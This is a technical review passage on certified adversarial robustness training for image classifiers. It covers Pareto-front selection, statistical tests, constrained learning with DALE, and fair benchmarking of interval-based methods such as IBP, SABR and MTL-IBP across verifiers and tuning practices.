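Choosing a network by a weighted sum of clean and certified accuracy gives little control over the result. In the example at 2/255, every weight on clean accuracy from 18% to 78% selects the same SABR network. A weight of 80% selects the one with 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy, which gains 1.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.1 points of certified accuracy. No weight selects the SABR network with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy, although it is the best choice for a clean accuracy floor of 80%. It lies slightly below the straight line between two other networks on the front, and a weighted sum never selects such a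 point.

The floor rule ignores any clean accuracy above the floor. With the floor at 79.0%, it selects MTL-IBP (79.10% clean, 64.61% certified) over SABR (81.96% clean, 64.11% certified), losing 2.9 points of clean accuracy to gain half a point of certified accuracy. A sensible refinement is to treat certified accuracies within about half a point of the best as tied and choose the tied network with the highest clean accuracy.

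### What "comparable" means statistically

An accuracy of 80% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. This is how much the accuracy typically varies between test sets of that size drawn from the same source. For a certified accuracy of 64%, the standard error is 0.48 points. The MTL-IBP network with 81.54% clean accuracy is above the 81.5% floor by only four images, which is poor evidence that it would stay above the floor on new images.

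Training adds further variation, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points for Kaulen and colleagues' networks. They treat any larger difference from earlier results as significant, but that threshold is too low for comparing single runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs of the same setting differ by more than 0.5 points nearly half the time. SABR's lead of 1.29 points at the floor of 81.5% is 1.8 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such runs, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

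Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired test takes advantage of this by considering only the images on which exactly one network is right. If the baseline alone is right on b images and the candidate alone on c images, out of n in total, then

    difference in accuracy  =  (c − b) / n

    standard error          ≈  √(b + c) / n

The approximation holds when the difference is small. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this kind of data, checks whether c and b differ by more than chance would explain. It needs the result for each image, because the two overall accuracies don't determine b and c.

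A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a candidate network's drop in clean accuracy from the baseline is acceptably small. The user first fixes the largest acceptable drop, called the non-inferiority margin, which is unrelated to the margin between class scores. The drop fixed in step 2 of the selection procedure can serve as this margin. The candidate passes if the lower confidence limit on its accuracy minus the baseline's rules out a larger drop. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two networks are equally accurate, because the test may have too few images to detect a difference.

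Suppose the baseline has 80.0% clean accuracy, the candidate has 79.5%, and the acceptable loss is 1 point. The table shows two possible results on 10,000 images.

| Images on which exactly one network is right | Standard error | McNemar's test: p-value | Lower 95% limit on the difference | Loss above 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 points | 0.01 | −0.83 points | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 0.11 | −1.02 points | no |

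In the first row, the candidate is measurably worse than the baseline but still acceptable. In the second, the difference isn't significant, but the candidate fails because its clean accuracy might be more than 1 point below the baseline.

A candidate whose true accuracy is exactly at the floor has a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true accuracy must be about 2.5 standard errors above the floor, which is 0.5 points in the first row and 0.8 in the second. The floor for the validation images should therefore be higher than the one for the final test. Choosing the best of many candidates also favours those whose measured accuracy is high by chance. Among 20 equally good settings whose measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest measured accuracy will on average be 0.9 points above the true accuracy.

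The paired test compares two trained networks, which is enough for someone who will deploy one of them, but a claim about the setting requires repeated training runs at each setting. With five runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between the two average accuracies has a standard error of 0.32 points from training variation alone.

### Limiting the clean loss during training

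Constrained learning puts a limit on clean performance into the training problem itself. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, developed a general theory of training under such limits. They proved that if a class of models can be learned from a finite sample without constraints, it can also be learned with them, and that the number of examples needed grows in the same way. Their robustness example minimises the clean loss subject to a limit on the adversarial loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reversed the roles:

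    minimise    average worst-case loss
    subject to  average clean loss  ≤  ρ

Gradient descent can't enforce the limit ρ directly. Robey and colleagues therefore add the violation to the objective, multiplied by a number ν that is never negative:

    average worst-case loss  +  ν · (average clean loss − ρ)

Training changes the weights to lower this expression and changes ν to raise it. Their algorithm, DALE, starts with ν = 0 and repeats three steps:

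1. Perturb each image with several gradient steps that raise its loss, adding random noise at each step.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images plus ν times the clean loss.
3. Add η · (average clean loss − ρ) to ν, where η is a step size, and reset ν to zero if it becomes negative.

With a limit of ρ = 0.8 and a step size of η = 0.1, for example, a clean loss of 1.3 raises ν by 0.05, and a clean loss of 0.6 lowers it by 0.02. In the training run that Robey and colleagues plotted, the clean loss started above the limit and ν rose. After several epochs the clean loss met the limit and ν began to fall, which shifted the emphasis back to robustness.

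For a fixed ν, the objective is equivalent to mixing the two losses with a weight of κ = ν/(1 + ν) on the clean one. DALE therefore automatically sets a loss weight that the user has to choose in IBP training. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. The last column is adversarial accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and none of these networks has certificates. TRADES is an adversarial-training method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images.

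| Training method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE with ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

With ρ = 0.8, DALE had higher clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than both PGD training and TRADES. The results only partly support Robey and colleagues' conclusion that DALE's robustness depends on updating ν during training. A fixed ν of 0.1 did better on both measures than the adaptive version with ρ = 0.5. With the two looser limits, the adaptive version was more accurate under attack than the fixed one but less accurate on clean data.

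The better argument for the adaptive version is that ρ is easier to use as a control than the fixed weight on the clean loss. Tightening the limit raised clean accuracy each time, as expected, but raising the fixed weight from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered it by 1.9 points.

### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues prove that the multiplier approach comes close to solving the original problem, and that the clean loss on new data exceeds ρ by no more than a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the network's outputs. It also needs three other assumptions:

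- For any two networks, another network of the same architecture approximately reproduces any weighted average of their outputs.
- At least one network meets the limit with room to spare.
- For every network the architecture allows, both the clean and the worst-case loss on the training set are close to their values on new data.

The first assumption, together with convexity, removes dents like the one that made the weighted sum fail. The average of two networks has clean and worst-case losses no higher than the averages of the two networks' losses. The front of achievable losses therefore has almost no dents, and a suitable ν can reach any part of it, although the front of accuracies can still have dents.

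The third assumption is hard for large networks to meet. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network made almost no errors on the CIFAR-10 training images but many on the test images, so a limit on the training loss would have had little effect. Updating ν from the clean loss on held-out images would be safer. The theorem also applies to an exact minimiser, which gradient descent may not find.

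Even when the loss stays within its limit, accuracy can fall below the desired minimum. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on every image has 100% accuracy and a cross-entropy loss of 0.60. A second network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of images and 0.02 on the rest has 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.40. Only the second network would meet a loss limit of 0.5, although it is less accurate.

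A very low loss guarantees some accuracy. When an image is misclassified, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least 0.69 to the total loss and the error rate is at most ρ/0.69. A guarantee of 80% clean accuracy would require ρ of about 0.14. Setting ρ to 0.8 or 1.0 guarantees no accuracy, although the networks trained with those limits reached 85.0% and 82.1%. The user therefore has to try several values of ρ and check the clean accuracy of each network.

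*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to bounded losses that need not be convex. The theory therefore covers limits on rates such as the share of errors, including an accuracy floor. But an error count has no useful gradient, so training would still need a smooth loss to update the weights, though it could use the measured accuracy to update ν.

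Chamon and colleagues also note that a constrained problem may have no solution. If no network can reach the required clean accuracy, ν will keep growing and the robust term will matter less and less. In one of their examples, enforcing limits strictly on a finite sample almost always selects the worse of two candidates. The better candidate is exactly at both limits, so sampling error puts it over one of them, leaving only the other candidate, which has twice the loss. A strict clean-accuracy floor can reject the best setting for the same reason.

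### Using a certified loss

The DALE experiments all concern attacks. For certified training, the natural change would be to replace the attack loss with the IBP loss or a mixed loss such as MTL-IBP's. Chamon and Ribeiro mention a partial precedent, earlier work that used an upper bound on the worst-case error in a constrained problem. A certified loss such as IBP's is also an upper bound on that error.

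With the IBP loss, ν would need a wide range, because the final κ values that Kaulen and colleagues' search selected for IBP at 2/255 correspond to ν between about 0.2 and 8. The timing might also need adjusting, because DALE starts with ν = 0. Starting from a larger ν would keep the tuned IBP schedules' early emphasis on clean accuracy.

The existing guarantee would not carry over directly. Its proof requires networks with nearly equal outputs to have nearly equal losses. That holds for the true worst-case loss, but two networks can compute almost the same function and still have very different interval bounds.

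## What makes a comparison between certified methods fair?

Papers on certified training often compare a new method with results copied from earlier papers, because retraining and re-verifying the older methods takes a lot of computation. The copied results may come from different code, a weaker verifier or less careful tuning, and each of these can change certified accuracy by as much as a new training method does. Two studies reran the main interval-based methods under common conditions. CTBENCH (Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared one tuned setting of each method, and Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared whole Pareto fronts.

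### Common code and tuning

Mao and colleagues implemented six certified methods in one code base and used each to train the same network, CNN7. For a given dataset and radius, all six methods used the same initialisation and number of epochs, and the same verifiers checked every network. Earlier papers reported the best of three training runs, while this benchmark's main results use one fixed random seed.

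The benchmark also corrected two faults in how earlier code computed the means and variances for batch normalisation. Some code split large batches to save memory and then used the mean and variance of each piece. Other code used different means and variances for the clean and robust losses, so the two losses came from slightly different networks. With this corrected, the benchmark could mix the two losses, which improved both clean and certified accuracy at small radii.

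For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, tuning raised certified accuracy far more than the new code did. The published figure was 93.10%. The same hyperparameters gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues don't consider the two effects fully separate, since the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

In another test by Mao and colleagues, the code mattered more than the training method. They trained a smaller network, CNN5, with their own code and with the older code of De Palma and colleagues. With the older code, MTL-IBP certified 91.45% of images and IBP 81.81%. With the new code, MTL-IBP certified 92.49% and IBP 92.88%, so MTL-IBP went from leading by 9.6 points to trailing by 0.4. The test favours the new code, because both versions used hyperparameters that Mao and colleagues had tuned for CNN7. But someone who saw only the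 older code's results would have credited MTL-IBP with an advantage that disappears when IBP training is better configured.

The table shows by how many percentage points the best recent method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) beats IBP in certified accuracy. The last column comes from the settings that Kaulen and colleagues published, which, of these recent methods, include only SABR and MTL-IBP.

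| Benchmark | Original papers | 2025 benchmark | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | not tested |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 8.85 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the claimed advantage of recent methods drops significantly under fair conditions. Their example is MNIST at 0.3, where IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best recent method's in the original papers but only 2.48% higher in the benchmark. The conclusion also holds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it is too strong for small radii. The lead shrank by about a fifth on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and hardly at all on TinyImageNet, and the later search widened it again.

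The tuning was also less equal than the shared code suggests. Mao and colleagues chose values from short lists and narrowed them by judgement, and they don't state how many runs each method received. For SABR, they started from the published box size and tried only larger boxes. On TinyImageNet, they ended with a box 0.4 times the training radius, while the later search selected 0.001 to 0.002. They weighted the clean loss by at most 0.3, below nearly all the values the later search chose for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

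### Why one setting per method misleads

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. Often neither network dominates the other, and which method looks better can then depend on the setting chosen for each. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues published an MTL-IBP network with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while Mao and colleagues published one with 78.82% and 64.41%. Mao and colleagues' STAPS network, with 77.05% and 64.21%, has higher certified accuracy than the first MTL-IBP network but is dominated by the second.

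Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare the methods' Pareto fronts. For each method and benchmark, their search works as follows:

1. Train networks with ten random settings.
2. Let the optimiser, which predicts accuracies with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, choose each further setting until 100 networks are finished.
3. Run the whole search with three random seeds, which gives 300 networks.
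4. Verify the networks completely if they lie on the front. Where several have almost the same accuracies, verify only one of them.

During the search, fast verifiers compute certified accuracy. IBP checks each image first, CROWN-IBP checks those that IBP could not certify, and CROWN checks the rest. The search requires at least 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy at 8/255, and at least 20% clean and 15% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet.

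The search measures progress by the area under the front, which is the share of all possible pairs of clean and certified accuracy that at least one network matches or beats. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers 48% of the pairs. A second network with 75% and 64% adds another 3% of the pairs (0.75 × 0.04).

The search varies 12 hyperparameters for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. A method with more hyperparameters may need a longer search, so giving every method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equally good tuning.

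### Rankings along the front

The table compares the benchmark's single settings with settings from the search. From each front the search produced, it shows the point that Kaulen and colleagues matched with the benchmark's result. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: 2025 benchmark | 2/255: 2026 search | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 2025 benchmark | 8/255: 2026 search | TinyImageNet: 2025 benchmark | TinyImageNet: 2026 search |
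|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

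The gains varied widely between methods. CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy, and SABR on TinyImageNet gained 11.5 and 6.5. MTL-IBP at 2/255 gained only 1.1 and 0.1. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in clean accuracy at 2/255 was about 11 points in the benchmark and 3.5 points after the search.

Part of CROWN-IBP's improvement comes from removing a shortcut called loss fusion, rather than from better hyperparameters. Loss fusion bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class's score separately, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. Mao and colleagues used it, but Kaulen and colleagues turned it off on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it. The two figures therefore compare one version of the method with another that needs more computation and also had a longer hyperparameter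 search.

The new code probably didn't cause the gains. Kaulen and colleagues retrained models in their own library with settings from the original papers and mostly got similar or lower accuracies. Among the results with a comparable verifier and network, the largest shortfall was for MTL-IBP at 8/255, where the fast verifiers certified 32.33% of images, compared with the published 34.64%. They also used batches four times the usual size for CIFAR-10, a change that had lowered performance in preliminary experiments.

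At the small radius of 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all four methods. SABR is better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. The pattern is the same on TinyImageNet, but MTL-IBP's margin is larger. Its network with 39.75% clean accuracy certifies 30.67% of images, while a SABR network with 40.61% certifies 28.86%.

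At 8/255, each of the four methods has at least one network on the combined front. Among published networks with at least 55% clean accuracy, the best certified accuracy is 34.72% for MTL-IBP, 34.26% for SABR, 33.77% for CROWN-IBP and 32.83% for IBP. The older methods do best at higher clean accuracy. A CROWN-IBP network with 61.43% clean and 28.72% certified accuracy is better on both measures than SABR's network, which has 59.12% and 28.68%.

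The benchmark understated IBP's performance at this radius. Its IBP and MTL-IBP networks had nearly the same certified accuracy, but IBP's clean accuracy was 5.8 points lower. The search found an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 1.6 and 0.2 points below the MTL-IBP network in the table.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best listed IBP network had 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy, compared with 98.66% and 93.73% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit there and advise caution about small reported improvements. That seems right, since the benchmark lists eight certified accuracies for the four recent methods on this task, four from the original papers and four from its own runs, and they all lie within about half a percentage point of each other.

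### The verifier can reverse the ranking

Mao and colleagues checked the same six networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three verifiers of increasing strength. MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives adversarial accuracy, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy.

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Under attack |
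|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The ranking under MN-BaB is the exact reverse of the ranking under IBP. The methods with the highest certified accuracy under MN-BaB have the loosest interval bounds and depend most on the verifier to compensate. A stronger verifier could widen their lead, because accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by 3.3 points for MTL-IBP but only 0.1 for IBP.

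The same reversal appears between published and retrained networks. In the original papers, SABR certifies 62.84% of images and IBP 52.85%. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained both and checked them with CROWN, SABR certified 46.29% and IBP 53.21%. Different verifiers explain only a small part of SABR's published lead. SABR's published figure comes from complete verification and IBP's apparently does not, but complete verification raised the benchmark's IBP network by only 1.8 points over plain interval bounds. With the same verifier for both, SABR's published lead would still be about eight points.

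Even the comparison of whole fronts depends on the verifier. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's front covers 48.2% of the possible accuracy pairs and SABR's covers 47.5%, apparently with certified accuracies from the fast verifiers. With the published settings and complete verification, MTL-IBP covers 52.7% and SABR covers 53.5%.

Complete verifiers give nearly the same results. Mao and colleagues ran two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, on the same CIFAR-10 networks. At 2/255, both tools certified the same 6,436 images, and only one tool certified another 15. At 8/255, their results differed on nine images. The choice of complete verifier therefore matters very little if the time limits are similar, but whether a study uses a complete verifier at all matters a great deal.

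The right verifier depends on how someone will use the certificates. A complete verifier gives the best measure of a network's provable robustness, and it suits a fixed set of images that need checking only once. Branch and bound is too slow for a system that must certify each new input as it arrives. At 2/255, complete verification took an average of 7 seconds per image for IBP networks and 52 seconds for SABR networks on an H100 GPU. If a system has only a fraction of a second per input, the IBP column of the table is the relevant one, and the oldest method does best there. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of gaining extra certificates through ever longer time limits.

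### What the search costs

The table adds up the hours that Kaulen and colleagues report for all four methods. Each job ran on one GPU.

| Benchmark | Search | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 hours | 3,883 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 hours | 1,605 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 hours | 1,714 hours |

The total is about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single GPU. Verification takes most of the time at 2/255, where the fast verifiers leave the most images undecided. On TinyImageNet, training takes longer than verification.

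Shorter time limits save much of the verification time. The 100-second limit, which preserved the CIFAR-10 fronts almost entirely, cut verification time at 2/255 by a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR, although Kaulen and colleagues report a reduction of more than tenfold. TinyImageNet needed a 250-second limit, which roughly halved the time.

A longer time limit raises the certified accuracies even when the same settings stay on the front. A paper that verified its own method for 1,000 seconds per image and a rival for 100 would therefore favour its own. The limit is also hard to interpret without knowing the hardware. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds too, but on an L4 or an older RTX 2080 Ti, which can examine fewer branches in that time than an H100.

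Cutting the number of trials is riskier. After 50 of the 100 trials per seed, most fronts were close to their final area. But SABR's area on TinyImageNet grew by another 9% in the second half of the search, and CROWN-IBP's grew by 3% to 6% on the three benchmarks. IBP's area never grew by more than about 1%, so stopping halfway would have made IBP look better relative to the methods that were still improving.

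### Tuning on the test images

Both studies chose hyperparameters using the same images on which they reported results, which favours settings that happened to do well on those images. This practice is common in certified training, and Kaulen and colleagues call it clearly problematic.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then verified the selected networks on the test images. The fronts tuned on the test images dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks generalise.

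The experiment may overstate the effect, because holding out 20% of the training data leaves 40,000 images for training instead of 50,000. Networks trained on fewer images usually do worse on new ones, regardless of which images were used for tuning. Kaulen and colleagues could have removed this difference by retraining networks with the selected settings on all 50,000 images before testing, but they don't mention doing so.

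Their software suggests that they did not retrain. They implemented the search in *CTRAIN*, a library from RWTH Aachen University. Its documented example splits off a validation set, runs the search, loads the stored weights of a selected network and evaluates them directly on the test set. The example uses the same batch size, number of trials and minimum accuracies as the study at 2/255, but the experiments may have used other scripts.

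The direction of the result is still credible, because selecting networks on the test images can only favour them on those images, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Retraining the validation-tuned settings on the full training set, with several seeds, would show how much of it remains. Until then, the published fronts are better evidence of how methods tuned with equal budgets rank than of the accuracy a user should expect on new images.

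### Lucky runs

The search trained each setting only once, so some settings reached the front through a lucky run and some good ones missed it. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the front settings for 2/255 with three seeds, the averages no longer formed a front, because some settings dominated others.

Variation between seeds can exceed the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues observed. In three-seed runs, Mao and colleagues found a standard deviation in certified accuracy of 0.68 points for IBP at 2/255 and 0.62 points for SABR at 8/255. The table gives certified accuracy at 8/255 for the five best methods in the benchmark.

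| Method | Main result | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |

STAPS moves from last place to first, and the differences between the five methods are too small to rank them. Across the whole benchmark, the main certified accuracy result is higher than the three-run average in 23 of 30 cases. Tuning with one seed would produce this pattern, because it favours settings that happen to do well with that seed.

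### When the fast verifiers mislead the search

The search can select a network only if it scores well under the fast verifiers. To test this proxy, Kaulen and colleagues computed the rank correlation between certified accuracy under CROWN and under complete verification for each completely verified front. A value of 1 means the networks have the same order under both, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The average over the 12 fronts is 0.76. One of the perfect values comes from a front with just two networks, and without it the average is 0.74.

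The overall average also hides a large difference between radii. The mean correlation is 0.95 at 8/255 but only 0.65 at 2/255, where MTL-IBP has the lowest value, 0.33. With ten networks, two unrelated rankings could easily show a correlation of 0.33 by chance. The test covers only networks that the proxy had already placed on the front. We don't know how many good networks the proxy rejected, because nobody ran complete verification on them.

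The search could have rejected networks as good as the benchmark's MTL-IBP network. CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% of images for that network, while MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. At 2/255, the search required at least 40% certified accuracy from the fast verifiers, so it would have rejected the network unless CROWN, which has tighter bounds, certified many more images than CROWN-IBP. After 300 trials, the search's best MTL-IBP network reached 64.61% certified accuracy, only 0.2 points more than the benchmark's. Either MTL-IBP is near its limit on CNN7, or using the fast verifiers as a proxy led the search away from better networks.

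A better compromise might be to run complete verification on a few hundred images for each promising setting during the search. With a random sample of 500 images, the standard error is about two percentage points. This is too large to tell the leading settings apart, but small enough to identify a network whose certified accuracy rises by 40 points under branch and bound.

### Architecture and extra data

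CNN7 is the usual network for comparing interval-based methods, but the best architecture may depend on the method. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search at 2/255 with CNN5, CNN9 and versions of CNN7 with half or twice as many filters. The wide version did very well for all four methods. But standard CNN7 networks made up more than half of SABR's combined front, mostly at high certified accuracy, and a CNN5 network appeared on the fronts of MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The 300-second time limit may favour the smaller networks because they are easier to verify.

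Restricting a comparison to one architecture can also leave out the strongest competitor. At 8/255, the 1-Lipschitz network SortNet beats the benchmark's best result, MTL-IBP on CNN7, by 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 5.0 points of certified accuracy. The fronts at this radius compare only interval-based losses on similar convolutional networks, so they don't establish what certified training in general can achieve.

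Extra training data can have a larger effect than the choice of method. Adding synthetic images to the training data of BRONet with logit annealing, a Lipschitz network, raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 by 12.0 points. A method that uses extra images needs a baseline that uses the same images, because otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

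Comparisons between families of methods are harder still. Mao and colleagues compared their results with an adaptive form of randomized smoothing, which certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and concluded that deterministic methods dominate for ℓ∞ perturbations. But the best smoothed classifier of Salman and colleagues had already certified 68.2% at this radius, possibly with the help of extra data, so it remains unclear whether deterministic methods are better at 2/255. At 8/255, smoothing is much weaker in both sets of results, so the conclusion of Mao and colleagues is safer. They also note that smoothing papers differ widely in architecture, training and noise, and that the field would benefit from its own common benchmark.

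### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison only if the paper states the conditions for every method, including the baselines. The table lists the main conditions and how the two studies handled them.

| Item | 2025 benchmark | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ordinary training and published certified results | published certified results |
| Test radius and training radius | both, for every method | both, for up to three settings per front |
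| Architecture | CNN7, with a check on CNN5 | CNN7, with four others at 2/255 |
| Extra training data | none | none |
| Tuning budget | lists of values, without the number of runs | 300 networks per method and benchmark |
| Data used for tuning | the evaluation images | the test images, with a validation set as a check |
| Complete verifier | MN-BaB | αβ-CROWN |
| Time limit per image | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds, or 300 for MNIST and the other architectures |
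| Seeds | one, plus three-run averages | one per setting, plus three-run averages at 2/255 |
| Trade-off | mainly one setting per method | the whole front |

A paper should report the training radius together with the box size for SABR, and together with the attack radius for MTL-IBP. If the network was selected using a validation set, the paper should state whether it was then retrained on all the training images. If a method distils from a teacher network, its training budget should include the teacher's training.

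Many research groups lack the resources to compute a full front. They can instead tune each method until its clean accuracy matches the baseline's and then compare certified accuracies. This supports a conclusion only about that level of clean accuracy, since SABR does better than MTL-IBP on some parts of the front and worse on others.

Publishing the trained networks makes many of these problems easier to fix later. Hugging Face's *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* provides 145 networks from the final fronts, so others can check them with a different verifier, time limit or set of images, and can compare methods image by image. Image-by-image comparison is useful because certified networks largely succeed and fail on the same images. In the benchmark at 2/255, all six methods certified 4,311 of the 10,000 images and none certified another 2,350, so only a third of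 the images distinguish the methods.
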